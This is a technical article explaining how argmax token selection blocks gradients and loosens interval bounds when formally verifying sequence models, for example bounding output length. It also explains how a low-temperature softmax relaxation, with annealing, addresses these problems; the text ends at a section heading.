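# Differentiable relaxations of argmax decoding for verifying sequence models

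## How a sequence model picks tokens and what verification asks of it

A differentiable relaxation of argmax decoding uses a smooth weighted average in place of the step where a sequence model commits to one output token. Sequence models, such as the language models behind chatbots, produce their output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each chosen token becomes part of the input to the next step. The choice is a sudden jump in an otherwise continuous calculation. This makes it harder to prove that a model always behaves in a required way, such as stopping within a set number of tokens, or to train a model so that such a proof succeeds.

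### One decoding step

An autoregressive model generates from left to right, so that each token depends on the input and on the tokens before it. Let V be the vocabulary, the finite list of tokens the model can produce, and let x be the input: a prompt, a sentence to translate, an image to caption. Step t starts from a vector eₜ, which represents the latest token, and a hidden state hₜ, which carries over what the model has computed so far. In a recurrent network the state is a vector of fixed size. In a transformer, the usual architecture of large language models, hₜ stands for the whole preceding context. The network f turns the two into a new state and one real number for every token in V:

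(zₜ, hₜ₊₁) = f(eₜ, hₜ)

The numbers zₜ(v) are the logits. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function exponentiates these scores and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The order stays the same, so the most probable token is always the one with the largest logit. Greedy decoding picks that token at every step:

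yₜ = argmax over v in V of zₜ(v)

In the example, yₜ is "all". A token's margin is its own logit minus the largest logit among the other tokens, and it measures how clearly the token wins or loses. The margin of "all" is 0.3. A token with a positive margin is the sole winner. If two tokens tie for first place, the software needs a fixed rule to choose between them.

The next step needs a vector, not a word. Let dₜ be the one-hot vector of the choice, with a 1 at the position of yₜ and 0 everywhere else; for "all" it is (1, 0, 0, 0). The model also holds a learned vector E(v), the embedding, for each token v. The input to the next step is then

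eₜ₊₁ = Σ dₜ(v) E(v), summed over all v in V, which equals E(yₜ)

Software usually skips the multiplication and reads E(yₜ) directly from a table, which is why this step is called an embedding lookup. Writing it as a sum is still more useful, because the sum is also defined for weights other than a single 1 with zeros elsewhere.

The model repeats this step with eₜ₊₁ and hₜ₊₁ until it picks the end token, a special vocabulary entry that stops the output. Deployed systems usually cap the output length as well. The input x enters at the start of the loop, in a place that depends on the model. *Knowing When to Stop* (Wang, Bunel and colleagues, 2019), the first study to apply formal verification to output length, used an image captioner that takes the encoded picture as e₁ and a translation model that takes the encoded source sentence as h₁. The term "hard decoder" refers to the model with its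 real argmax choices, rather than any smoothed version of it.

Greedy decoding is deterministic, so each input x has a single output. Jurafsky and Martin note that practitioners avoid it with large models because it produces generic and repetitive text, and that they usually draw each token at random according to its probability. A guarantee about greedy output does not carry over to sampled output. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) measured how much probability greedy decoding ignores in a small model that plans manufacturing operations. One version had 100% accuracy on its test set but still placed over 9% of its probability on completions that greedy decoding never selects.

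According to *Lec 10*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes on text generation, greedy decoding in large distributed systems can return different outputs for the same input because low-precision arithmetic rounds slightly differently from one run to the next.

### Specifications, counterexamples and proofs

A specification is a relationship between inputs and outputs that has to hold. It consists of a set S of inputs and a condition on the output, and it is true only if the output meets the condition for every x in S. The running example comes from Wang and colleagues. Let len(x) be the first step at which the hard decoder picks the end token, so that the count includes that token. The specification is

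len(x) ≤ K for every x in S

or, in words, every input in this set gives an output of at most K tokens. The condition looks modest, but overlong outputs waste computation, which an attacker could provoke on purpose, and they can break downstream software that expects a certain length. Ties aside, the same condition reads in terms of margins: for every x in S, the end token has a positive margin at some step from 1 to K. A violation is an input for which some other token beats the end token at all K steps.

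A proof applies only to inputs in S, so the choice of S matters. For images, Wang and colleagues used all pictures in which each pixel value is within δ of the corresponding value in a given picture, which is an infinite set. For translation, they used all sentences of the same length as a given one, with at most a fraction δ of the tokens changed. That set is finite but far too large to check sentence by sentence.

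There are two ways to check whether a specification is true. One is to search for a violation, typically by starting at some input in S and changing it step by step in the direction that brings the output closer to breaking the condition. Finding a violation proves the specification false, since anyone can run the model on that input and see the condition fail, but a failed search doesn't prove it true. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of a handwritten eight on which a gradient-based search, with 200 iterations and 10 random restarts, found no small change that altered the network's answer. Exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network answer "two".

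An exhaustive search that finds no counterexample is a proof, but such a search is rarely feasible. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) counted 2,951 variants of even the six-word sentence "you've seen them a million times" with up to three typos, where a typo could only replace a character with a neighbour on the keyboard.

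The other way is to prove, without checking the inputs one by one, that no violation exists. A program that attempts this is called a verifier, and it can report that the specification holds, that something violates it, or that the result is inconclusive. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as *sound* if its proofs are valid and its counterexamples genuine, and as *complete* if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) also require a sound verifier to be correct when it answers "holds", but they treat a false report of a violation as a failure of completeness rather than soundness.

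In the worst case, a complete method has to enumerate an enormous number of cases. Incomplete methods fail to prove some true specifications, but they can handle larger networks. They usually compute bounds, and a bound is sound if no input in S can violate it.

Most of these verification methods were developed for classifiers, which produce an answer in one forward pass. The survey by Liu and colleagues excludes recurrent networks, and Spieker and colleagues observe that the well-known deterministic verifiers check a single forward pass. Generating K tokens takes K passes, with an argmax and an embedding lookup between consecutive passes, and a proof about len(x) has to cover all of these steps.

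### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to get sound bounds. It starts with lower and upper bounds on each input coordinate, chosen to cover all of S, and uses them to compute lower and upper bounds on every quantity in the network, layer by layer, up to the logits. L(q) and U(q) denote the lower and upper bounds on a quantity q.

An affine layer computes r = Wq + c, with a matrix of weights W and a constant vector c. Where a weight is positive, the output is smallest when the input is smallest. Where it is negative, the output is smallest when the input is largest. So the rule splits W into W⁺, which keeps the positive entries and sets the rest to zero, and W⁻, which does the same for the negative ones:

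L(r) = W⁺ L(q) + W⁻ U(q) + c

U(r) = W⁺ U(q) + W⁻ L(q) + c

Gowal and colleagues use an equivalent form that needs two matrix multiplications instead of four. They pass the midpoint of each interval through the layer as usual and multiply the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights. For an activation function g that never decreases and is applied to each coordinate separately, the new bounds are g(L(r)) and g(U(r)). This rule covers the common activation ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0.

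Suppose a layer has one output, r = 2q₁ − q₂ + 0.5, where q₁ lies in [0, 1] and q₂ in [1, 3]. The lower bound of r is 2·0 − 3 + 0.5 = −2.5, and the upper bound is 2·1 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Using midpoints and half-widths gives the same interval. The input midpoints, 0.5 and 2, give an output midpoint of 2·0.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the input half-widths, 0.5 and 1, give an output half-width of 2·0.5 + 1·1 = 2, so r lies in −0.5 ± 2. After a ReLU, the interval is [0, 1.5].

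That interval is tight, since q₁ and q₂ can reach both ends of it. Interval bounds can become loose in later layers because they don't track which quantities depend on the same inputs. Suppose a later layer subtracts the ReLU output from a copy of itself. The true result is always 0, but the interval rule pairs the smallest value of one with the largest of the other and returns [−1.5, 1.5]. A verifier that relies on these bounds could not confirm that the result stays below 1. Because it is sound but incomplete, it would have to return "unknown" even though the property is true.

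The method is attractive because computing the bounds takes only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. At the last layer, the bounds give an interval for every logit. If the lower bound on one token's logit is above the upper bounds on all the others, argmax decoding selects that token for every input in S. Xie and Alanwar (2026) read their certificates off the logits this way in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, with the caveat that the guarantee applies to the network in exact real arithmetic, not to the deployed copy with its rounding errors.

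The bounds are also differentiable in the network's weights, so a training procedure can lower a worst-case bound on the violation of a specification together with the ordinary loss. This is called verified training. Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that interval bounds, which are loose on an arbitrary network, can become tight on a network trained with them. According to Xie and Alanwar, most verified training is still based on interval bounds.

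### A toy step

A single decoding step with made-up numbers shows what the argmax does to these bounds. The vocabulary has three tokens, *a*, *b* and *end*, and each embedding is a single number. For some set S of inputs, interval bound propagation gives the following bounds on the logits at step t.

| Token | Embedding E(v) | Lower bound on logit | Upper bound on logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
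| *b* | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| *end* | 0 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

The end token cannot be picked at this step, because its logit is at most −0.6 and that of *a* is at least 1.0. The output therefore does not end here for any input in S, and if t equals K, every input in S whose output has reached this step violates the length specification.

The bounds do not determine whether the hard decoder picks *a* or *b*. If the logits of *a* and *b* are 1.4 and 0.8, it picks *a* and feeds 1.0 into the next step. If they are 1.0 and 1.2, it picks *b* and feeds in 1.2. Both pairs of logits lie within the bounds, though the bounds do not establish that any input in S produces either pair. The hard decoder never feeds back a value between 1.0 and 1.2. It also never feeds back 0, the value for *end*, because choosing *end* stops the output.

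## Why picking the top token blocks gradients and loosens bounds

In the toy step, the logit of *b* stays at 1.1 while the logit of *a* falls slowly from 1.4. The decoder feeds back 1.0, the embedding of *a*, until the two logits meet, and then feeds back 1.2, the embedding of *b*. While the fed-back value is constant, its gradient is zero, so a gradient method has no direction to follow. Because the value then jumps, a verifier must allow for both embeddings whenever its bounds on the logits don't determine which token is chosen.

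### A derivative of zero

Suppose token v leads at step t by a margin m > 0, and every logit then moves by at most ε. The logit of v falls by at most ε and any rival's rises by at most ε, so v still leads by at least m − 2ε. If ε < m/2, the one-hot vector dₜ does not change. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (2026) applies this rule to rounding. If two runs of the same model produce logits that differ by at most ε, a gap of more than 2ε guarantees that both runs pick the same token. In the four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, "all" leads by 0.3, so the choice stays the same if every logit moves by less than 0.15.

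Every logit vector without a tie for first place therefore has a neighbourhood in which dₜ is constant, and all the partial derivatives there are zero:

∂dₜ(u)/∂zₜ(v) = 0 for all tokens u and v

At a tie for first place, an arbitrarily small change in the logits switches dₜ to a different vector, so no derivative exists. Exact ties lie only on the boundaries between regions where dₜ is constant, so in practice a gradient method almost always gets a derivative of zero. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, describes these derivatives as well defined almost everywhere but uninformative. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) notes that for maximisation in general, the maximiser almost never changes as the scores vary, which prevents any learning by backpropagation. Allowing mixtures of tokens doesn't help by itself, because the mixture with the highest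 average logit puts all its weight on the top token.

Denamganaï and Subr (2026), in *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, use gradients to look for prompts that lead to a given output, and they count two obstacles in an ordinary language model. One is the selection of the next token. The other is the embedding lookup, because its argument is a token's position in the vocabulary, and a position cannot change by a small amount. Writing the lookup as the sum Σ dₜ(v) E(v) removes the lookup obstacle. The sum is linear in dₜ, and its derivative with respect to dₜ(v) is simply E(v). By the chain rule, though, the path from the logits to the next embedding has to multiply that derivative by the derivative of the argmax:

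∂eₜ₊₁/∂zₜ(v) = Σ E(u) · ∂dₜ(u)/∂zₜ(v), summed over all u in V, which equals 0

A zero derivative does not mean that the choice is unimportant. Let the logits at the step after the toy step depend on the embedding e that it receives, with the hidden state held fixed:

z(*end*) = e + 0.1

z(*a*) = 2e − 1.2

z(*b*) = 1 − e

If the decoder has just picked *a*, then e is 1.0, the three logits are 1.1, 0.8 and 0, and the end token wins by a margin of 0.3. If it has just picked *b*, then e is 1.2, the logits are 1.3, 1.2 and −0.2, and the margin is 0.1. Switching from *a* to *b* cuts the end token's margin by two thirds, but the derivative of that margin with respect to the earlier logits of *a* and *b* is zero on both sides of the tie.

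### The paths that still carry gradient

The choice blocks only one of the routes from one step to the next. The network also passes on the hidden state hₜ₊₁, and no argmax stands in that route. For a weight or an input coordinate q, the derivative of the next logits is a sum of three parts:

dzₜ₊₁/dq = (direct effect of q on this step) + (effect through hₜ₊₁) + (effect through eₜ₊₁)

When q is part of the input, it has no direct effect after the first step, and the argmax makes its effect through eₜ₊₁ zero, but its effect through the hidden state remains. In the captioning model of Wang and colleagues, the encoded picture enters as e₁ and shapes h₂, which shapes every later state. The logits at step 10 can therefore have a nonzero gradient with respect to each pixel, even though the model has made nine choices by then.

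In a transformer, every layer computes vectors at each position, and later positions read these vectors through attention. The vectors at prompt positions depend smoothly on the prompt embeddings, so a gradient still runs from any later logit back to those embeddings. (If the prompt consists of words, the gradient stops there because words are discrete.) At positions that hold generated tokens, the token's embedding counts as a constant. From the second layer on, however, the vectors at those positions also contain what the first layer read from the prompt, and this part does carry gradient.

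Many weights still get gradients. For example, the chosen token's embedding gets one, which measures how later logits would change if that embedding moved slightly. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* describes the same pattern in programs with if-else statements, where gradients flow through the branch that runs but not through the condition that selected it.

Automatic differentiation thus treats the generated tokens as constants. Away from ties, this gives the correct gradient of the hard decoder, but that gradient contains no term for the effect of picking a different token. This effect can be decisive for a specification on output length. For example, a model that keeps repeating one word might have stopped much sooner if an earlier word had been different. A gradient can include such effects only if a smooth function replaces the argmax, at least while the software computes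 derivatives.

### Why ordinary training does not run into the problem

Sequence models normally learn by teacher forcing. At each training step, the model receives the previous token of an example output, regardless of which token it would have picked, and the loss is the negative log probability it assigns to the example's next token. Dive into Deep Learning's *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* contrasts this with actual use, in which the decoder feeds back its own tokens.

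Teacher forcing sets eₜ₊₁ = E(yₜ*), where yₜ* is the training example's token at step t. This vector does not depend on the logits, and the training computation contains no argmax. A model can therefore reach high accuracy without any gradient passing through token selection.

The drawback is that the model never trains on contexts its own choices create. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) pointed out that one early mistake can lead a model into states that did not occur in training, where further mistakes accumulate. For each token during training, they randomly fed in either the true previous token or the model's own, and made the model's own more likely as training went on. In image captioning, this raised the BLEU-4 score, a measure of word overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. A model that always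 received its own tokens during training scored only 11.2. They noted that gradients could in principle pass back through the choice of token, but left that for future work.

*Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2017) showed how training suffers when gradients can't pass through the choice of the top token. Suppose the correct translation is "The cat purrs" and the model produces "The dog barks". At the third word, training raises the score of "purrs" after "dog", although the mistake was scoring "dog" above "cat" at the second word. The loss at the second word does push the model towards "cat", but it doesn't depend on how much the mistake harmed the rest of the sentence. The training loss also jumps wherever a small change in the weights flips an earlier choice.

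Training for a specification is harder still, because len(x) ≤ K does not provide a correct token for each step. It requires only that the end token have the highest score at some point in the first K steps, and it covers inputs in S that have no example output. If the end token scores too low because of a word the model picked five steps earlier, no separate loss term corrects that word, so the gradient would have to pass back through the argmax that picked it. Teacher forcing cannot solve this, since the specification applies to the tokens the model itself picks.

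### Bounds on the one-hot vector

Picking the top token also loosens bounds. Suppose interval bound propagation has produced a lower bound L(zₜ(v)) and an upper bound U(zₜ(v)) for the logit of every token v. Since dₜ(v) is always 0 or 1, its tightest interval must be [1, 1], [0, 0] or [0, 1].

Two extreme cases determine which of these it is. In the least favourable case for v, its own logit is at its lower bound and every rival's logit is at its upper bound. If v wins even then, it wins for every input in S. In the most favourable case, its own logit is at its upper bound and all the rivals are at their lower bounds, and if v loses even then, it always loses. The rule is therefore:

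- dₜ(v) = 1 if L(zₜ(v)) > U(zₜ(u)) for every other token u
- dₜ(v) = 0 if U(zₜ(v)) < L(zₜ(u)) for some other token u
- dₜ(v) lies in [0, 1] otherwise

When neither of the first two lines applies, the bounds allow some logits for which v wins or ties for first place and others for which it loses or ties. A verifier cannot safely narrow the interval without more information about how the logits vary together. If two bounds meet exactly, the result depends on how the software breaks ties, and [0, 1] is correct for any tie-breaking rule.

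The tokens that can still win form the candidate set. Let M be the largest of all the lower bounds at step t. A token is sure to lose if its upper bound is below some other token's lower bound, which is the same as being below M. So the candidate set is

Cₜ = {v in V : U(zₜ(v)) ≥ M}

Finding the set of possible top tokens takes one pass over the vocabulary to find M, the largest lower bound, and another to compare each token's upper bound with M. The set is never empty, because it always contains the token whose lower bound is M. If that token is the only member, every other token's upper bound is below M, so that token must be the top one.

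The number of remaining candidates depends on how wide the intervals are relative to the gaps between logits. If every interval extends by r on either side of a known value, a token remains a candidate as long as its value is within 2r of the highest one. With the logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 from the four-word example, the only candidate at r = 0.1 is "all". At r = 0.2, "the" is also a candidate, at r = 0.6 so is "your", and at r = 0.9 all four words are. Real vocabularies are much larger, so widening the bounds slightly can add many candidates. The translation model that Goyal and colleagues trained, for example, could choose among 32,000 words.

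### From candidates to the next embedding

In the toy step, M is 1.0, the lower bound on the logit of *a*. The upper bounds of *a* and *b* are at least 1.0, and the upper bound of *end* is below 1.0. The candidate set is therefore {*a*, *b*}, and the one-hot coordinates lie in [0, 1] for *a* and *b* and in [0, 0] for *end*.

The next step needs bounds on the embedding e = Σ dₜ(v) E(v). Applying the usual interval rule for affine layers to this sum multiplies each coordinate interval by its embedding and adds the results:

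1.0 · [0, 1] + 1.2 · [0, 1] + 0 · [0, 0] = [0, 2.2]

Alternatively, we can bound the next embedding using the candidate set. It must be E(v) for some candidate v, so it lies between the smallest and largest candidate embeddings. This gives [1.0, 1.2], the hull of the two embeddings.

Both intervals are sound, but the one from the coordinates is eleven times as wide because bounding each coordinate separately drops the condition that the coordinates sum to 1. The value 0 requires the vector (0, 0, 0), in which no token is selected, and 2.2 requires (1, 1, 0), in which two are. Since 0 is also the embedding of *end*, the coordinate intervals again allow a value that the logit bounds had already excluded.

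The gap grows with the number of candidates. In each coordinate of the embedding, the interval from the separate one-hot bounds is as wide as the sum of the candidates' absolute values, whereas the hull is only as wide as the difference between their largest and smallest values. Shifting the embeddings can also widen the interval without widening the hull. If we add 10 to every embedding in the toy model and subtract 10 at the start of the next layer, the model's behaviour doesn't change. The hull moves to [11.0, 11.2] and keeps its width, but the interval from the one-hot bounds becomes [0, 22.2].

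Embeddings in real models have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The simplest hull takes the candidates' minimum and maximum in each coordinate separately, and the resulting box can contain points far from any mixture of the candidates. With two candidates at (0, 1) and (1, 0), the box includes (1, 1). If the next layer adds the two coordinates, both candidates give 1, but the box allows any sum from 0 to 2.

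Huang and colleagues avoided this loss for changes to a text classifier's input by applying the first affine layer to every corner of the set of possible inputs before taking the minimum and maximum. The same order works for the candidates of a decoding step, and in this example it returns exactly 1. It requires one matrix multiplication per candidate, which can be done in advance for the whole vocabulary because the embeddings and the first layer's weights are fixed after training.

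Even then, the hull contains values that the hard decoder never feeds back, such as 1.1 in the toy step. To rule them out, a verifier has to treat the choice as discrete. Wang and colleagues did this by giving each token a variable that can only be 0 or 1 and requiring the variables to sum to 1, which turned the check into an integer-programming problem.

### How one open decision opens others

An open decision widens the input to the next step, and the wider input can leave the next decision open as well. With the logits defined earlier for the step after the toy step, the three ways of describing e lead to three different candidate sets:

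| What the verifier knows about e | z(*end*) | z(*a*) | z(*b*) | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1.0 or exactly 1.2 | 1.1 or 1.3 | 0.8 or 1.2 | 0 or −0.2 | *end* |
| Hull: [1.0, 1.2] | [1.1, 1.3] | [0.8, 1.2] | [−0.2, 0] | *end*, *a* |
| Coordinate intervals: [0, 2.2] | [0.1, 2.3] | [−1.2, 3.2] | [−1.2, 1.0] | *end*, *a*, *b* |

The end token has the highest logit whether the previous token was *a* or *b*, so the output always stops here. A verifier that uses the hull cannot confirm this because the intervals for *end* and *a* overlap between 1.1 and 1.2. They overlap because the rule compares the logit of *end* at e = 1.0 with the logit of *a* at e = 1.2. The verifier therefore has to continue to another step with *a* as the latest token, even though no input produces that continuation. If the current step is K, it has to report that it cannot determine whether the specification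 holds.

Bounding the difference between the two logits, rather than each logit separately, would be enough to prove that *end* wins here. The difference is 1.3 − e, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3 over the whole hull. With the interval [0, 2.2], even this doesn't prove it, since the difference is negative for any e above 1.3.

Over many steps, the bounds can become progressively looser. A wide interval for the embedding produces wide intervals for the logits, which admit more candidate tokens, and these widen the next hull. Once every token is a candidate, the hull covers the whole embedding table and cannot get any wider, but it also gives no information about which token the model picked.

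If the logit intervals leave only one candidate for the top token, the next embedding is a single known vector with no width, however wide those intervals are. The hard choice can therefore remove uncertainty as well as add it, depending on how the margins compare with the widths. The hidden state, however, keeps the width it has accumulated, and Xie and Alanwar describe recurrent networks in which that width grows from step to step even though the true range of the state stays small.

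### Why verified training stalls

Verified training is supposed to make bounds like these tighter by adjusting the weights, and for that the worst-case bound has to respond smoothly to small adjustments. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, proved that interval bounds change continuously with the weights in any network made of affine layers and ReLUs. An argmax breaks this property. Written as a formula, the lower bound on a one-hot coordinate is

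L(dₜ(v)) = 1 if L(zₜ(v)) > U(zₜ(u)) for every other token u, and 0 otherwise

The lower and upper bounds on each entry of the one-hot vector are always 0 or 1. When training changes the weights a little, the bounds on the logits move a little, but the bounds on the one-hot vector stay constant until a comparison between logit bounds flips, and then they jump. Their gradient with respect to the weights is therefore zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined.

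Suppose the specification for the toy model requires the output to stop at the step after the toy step. The natural quantity to train on is the end token's smallest margin under the bounds. Huang and colleagues used the corresponding worst case in their training loss, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. With the hull [1.0, 1.2], the smallest margin is 1.1 − 1.2 = −0.1, so the proof fails. It would succeed if the upper bound on the logit of *b* dropped from 1.2 to below 1.0, which would settle the earlier decision in favour of *a*. As that bound falls to 1.1 and then to 1.01, the candidates, the hull and the margin do not change. Just below 1.0, *b* drops out, e is exactly 1.0, and the margin jumps to 0.3. The margin's gradient with respect to the logit of *b* is zero until the jump, so it gives training no signal to lower the bound.

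Training can still improve the bounds, because the surviving gradient paths exist for bounds too. The ends of the hull are embeddings, which are trainable weights. If training moves the embedding of *b* from 1.2 to 1.1, the largest possible logit of *a* at the next step falls to 1.0 and the smallest margin rises to 0.1, which is enough for a proof. Training could also make the next step less sensitive to e. Both changes reduce the effect of the token choice without making the choice itself clearer, and they hurt accuracy if the next step needs to tell *a* from *b*.

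Jovanović and colleagues studied how jumps in the bounds affect verified training, though for image classifiers without an argmax inside the network. Some bounding methods are tighter than interval bounds but switch abruptly between formulas as the weights change. Near a switch, the gradient contains no information about the values on the other side, and gradient descent can cross into a region from which it does not recover. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, training with plain interval bounds yielded proofs for 86.8% of the test images. Training with hBox, whose bounds are always at least as tight but sometimes jump, yielded proofs for 83.7%.

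The two methods in that comparison differ in tightness as well as in jumps. Jovanović and colleagues separated these effects better in a further experiment, where they deliberately loosened the interval bounds before each ReLU, either by a constant amount or by an amount that rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern without exceeding the constant. With the constant set to 1.5, training with the constant loosening gave proofs for 77.3% of images on average. A sawtooth with few jumps gave 79.6%, but one with very many jumps gave 11.3%, about what a network achieves by answering "one" to every image. A few jumps are evidently harmless, at least when tighter bounds make up for them. The sawtooth bounds still slope between jumps, whereas the bounds on a one-hot vector are flat, so argmax has an additional handicap that this experiment did not test.

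*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) concludes that a loss for verified training needs to be continuous and smooth as well as based on tight bounds.

A missing gradient does the most harm at the start of training. According to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), interval bounds are very loose in this phase, and training with them alone frequently diverges even for ordinary classifiers. In a sequence model, loose bounds on the logits mean that many tokens could be the top one. Most of the relevant one-hot coordinates then have the interval [0, 1], and small changes to the weights don't change those intervals.

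## Replacing the choice with a low-temperature softmax

A low-temperature softmax replaces the argmax's jump from one token to another with a gradual transition. It gives almost all the weight to the top token and a little to the others, and these weights vary smoothly with the logits.

### The relaxed decoder

At step t, the relaxed decoder divides every logit by a temperature T > 0 and applies the softmax:

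pₜ(v) = exp(zₜ(v)/T) / Σ exp(zₜ(u)/T), summed over all u in V

The next step then receives a weighted average of all the embeddings:

eₜ₊₁ = Σ pₜ(v) E(v), summed over all v in V

The relaxed decoder computes the same sum as the hard decoder, with pₜ in place of the one-hot vector dₜ. The rest of the network stays the same. Goyal and colleagues built such a decoder in 2017 to train models for translation and for finding names in text, writing α for 1/T. Each step multiplies pₜ by the embedding table instead of doing a lookup, and on their hardware the decoder ran at about the same speed as the hard version.

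Suppose the logits in the toy step are 1.2 for *a*, 1.0 for *b* and −0.8 for *end*. The hard decoder feeds back 1.0, the embedding of *a*. At T = 0.1 the relaxed decoder puts a weight of 0.12 on *b* and feeds back 1.024, and at T = 0.01 it feeds back 1.0 to nine decimal places. At T = 1 the weights are 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07, so even the end token contributes to the average. The relaxed decoder therefore has no natural stopping point. One can study the length specification by running it for K steps and looking at the end token's margin at each step.

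The softmax weights depend only on the ratio of the logits to the temperature T. Doubling every logit has the same effect as halving T, so training can sharpen the softmax by scaling up the network's last layer, even if T is fixed.

### How low the temperature has to be

Let w be the top token and g its lead over the runner-up. The denominator of the softmax contains the term for w and other positive terms, so dropping the others can only make a weight larger. For any token v other than w,

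pₜ(v) ≤ exp(zₜ(v)/T) / exp(zₜ(w)/T) = exp(−(zₜ(w) − zₜ(v))/T) ≤ exp(−g/T)

Write |V| for the number of tokens. Adding up the |V| − 1 tokens other than w bounds the total weight that the softmax puts in the wrong place:

1 − pₜ(w) ≤ (|V| − 1) exp(−g/T)

*Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) proves the same inequality for networks that send each input to one of several subnetworks. To keep the error below some ε, it is enough that

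T ≤ g / ln((|V| − 1)/ε)

a condition that *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) states in terms of 1/T. With 50,000 tokens, a gap of 0.5 and an error of 0.01, the logarithm is about 15.4, and T has to be about 0.032 or less. The size of the vocabulary matters surprisingly little. With 10 tokens instead of 50,000, the limit only rises to 0.073. The gap matters much more, since half the gap requires half the temperature.

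The bound overestimates the error because it counts every rival as being as close as the runner-up. In the four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, where "all" leads by 0.3, the bound at T = 0.1 is 0.15 and the true error is 0.047. To guarantee an error of 0.01, the formula gives T = 0.053, although T = 0.065 would be low enough.

The error in the softmax weights makes the relaxed embedding differ from E(w) by Σ pₜ(v)(E(v) − E(w)), so the distance between them is at most (1 − pₜ(w)) times the largest distance between any two embeddings.

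### What happens to the gradient

The derivative of the softmax follows from its logarithm:

log pₜ(u) = zₜ(u)/T − log Σ exp(zₜ(w)/T), summed over all w in V

The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to zₜ(v) is (1 − pₜ(v))/T if u and v are the same token and −pₜ(v)/T if they are not. Multiplying by pₜ(u) gives the Jacobian, the table of all the partial derivatives:

∂pₜ(u)/∂zₜ(v) = pₜ(u) (1[u = v] − pₜ(v)) / T

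where 1[u = v] is 1 for the same token and 0 otherwise. In the chain rule for the next embedding, where the argmax contributed only zeros, there is now

∂eₜ₊₁/∂zₜ(v) = pₜ(v) (E(v) − eₜ₊₁) / T

Raising a token's logit moves the average towards that token's embedding, and moves it more if the token already has some weight. In the toy step with logits 1.2 and 1.0 and T = 0.1, the derivative with respect to the logit of *b* is 0.21. The end token's margin at the following step was 1.3 − e, so the gradient now shows that raising the logit of *b* would reduce that margin.

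A low temperature makes this gradient unreliable in a different way. With only two tokens, the derivative of the leader's weight with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p)/T:

| Temperature | Derivative at a gap of 0.5 | Derivative at a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.066 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 25 |

As a token's logit rises from far below its rival's to far above it, the token's weight goes from 0 to 1, so the derivative of the weight with respect to the logit integrates to 1 at any temperature. Lowering T concentrates the derivative in a narrower band around the tie. For a given gap g between the two logits, the derivative is largest when T is about 0.65g. At a gap of 0.5, that means T = 0.32, where the derivative is 0.45. At T = 0.032, the temperature the error bound requires for 50,000 tokens, the derivative for a single rival 0.5 behind is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which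 is too small to be useful for training.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) proves a precise limit on the steepness near a tie: if no logit moves by more than δ, no weight moves by more than δ/(2T). At T = 1 the constant is 1/2, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that this is the right constant for a whole family of norms. The worst case is two tokens that tie far ahead of all the others, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

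### Annealing

The usual compromise is annealing, or starting at a high temperature and lowering it during training. Many tokens receive a useful gradient early in training, and the relaxed decoder behaves more like the hard one later. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) used the schedule T = max(0.5, exp(−rt)) at training step t. With r = 0.0001, the temperature starts at 1 and reaches its floor of 0.5 after about 6,900 steps.

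The evidence that annealing helps is weak. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, the relaxed decoder beat scheduled sampling with hard choices on both tasks, but annealing made little difference. In name recognition, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 54.83 with hard choices, 55.88 with a fixed temperature and 56.33 with annealing. The corresponding BLEU scores in translation were 19.85, 20.28 and 20.18. Jang, Gu and Poole kept T at 1 for one of their tasks, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh reported in *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) that annealing was not important in their experiments.

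How often the model receives its own output may matter more. Goyal and colleagues kept the schedule from scheduled sampling, which gradually replaces the correct input tokens with the model's own. When they fed the model only its own output from the start, training still worked for name recognition, which has 10 possible labels, but became unstable for translation, which has a far larger vocabulary.

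Annealing also stops at some positive temperature, so the trained model still differs from the deployed one. A guarantee proved for the relaxed decoder may not hold for the hard decoder, and extending it requires a separate argument.

### Errors over many steps, and ties

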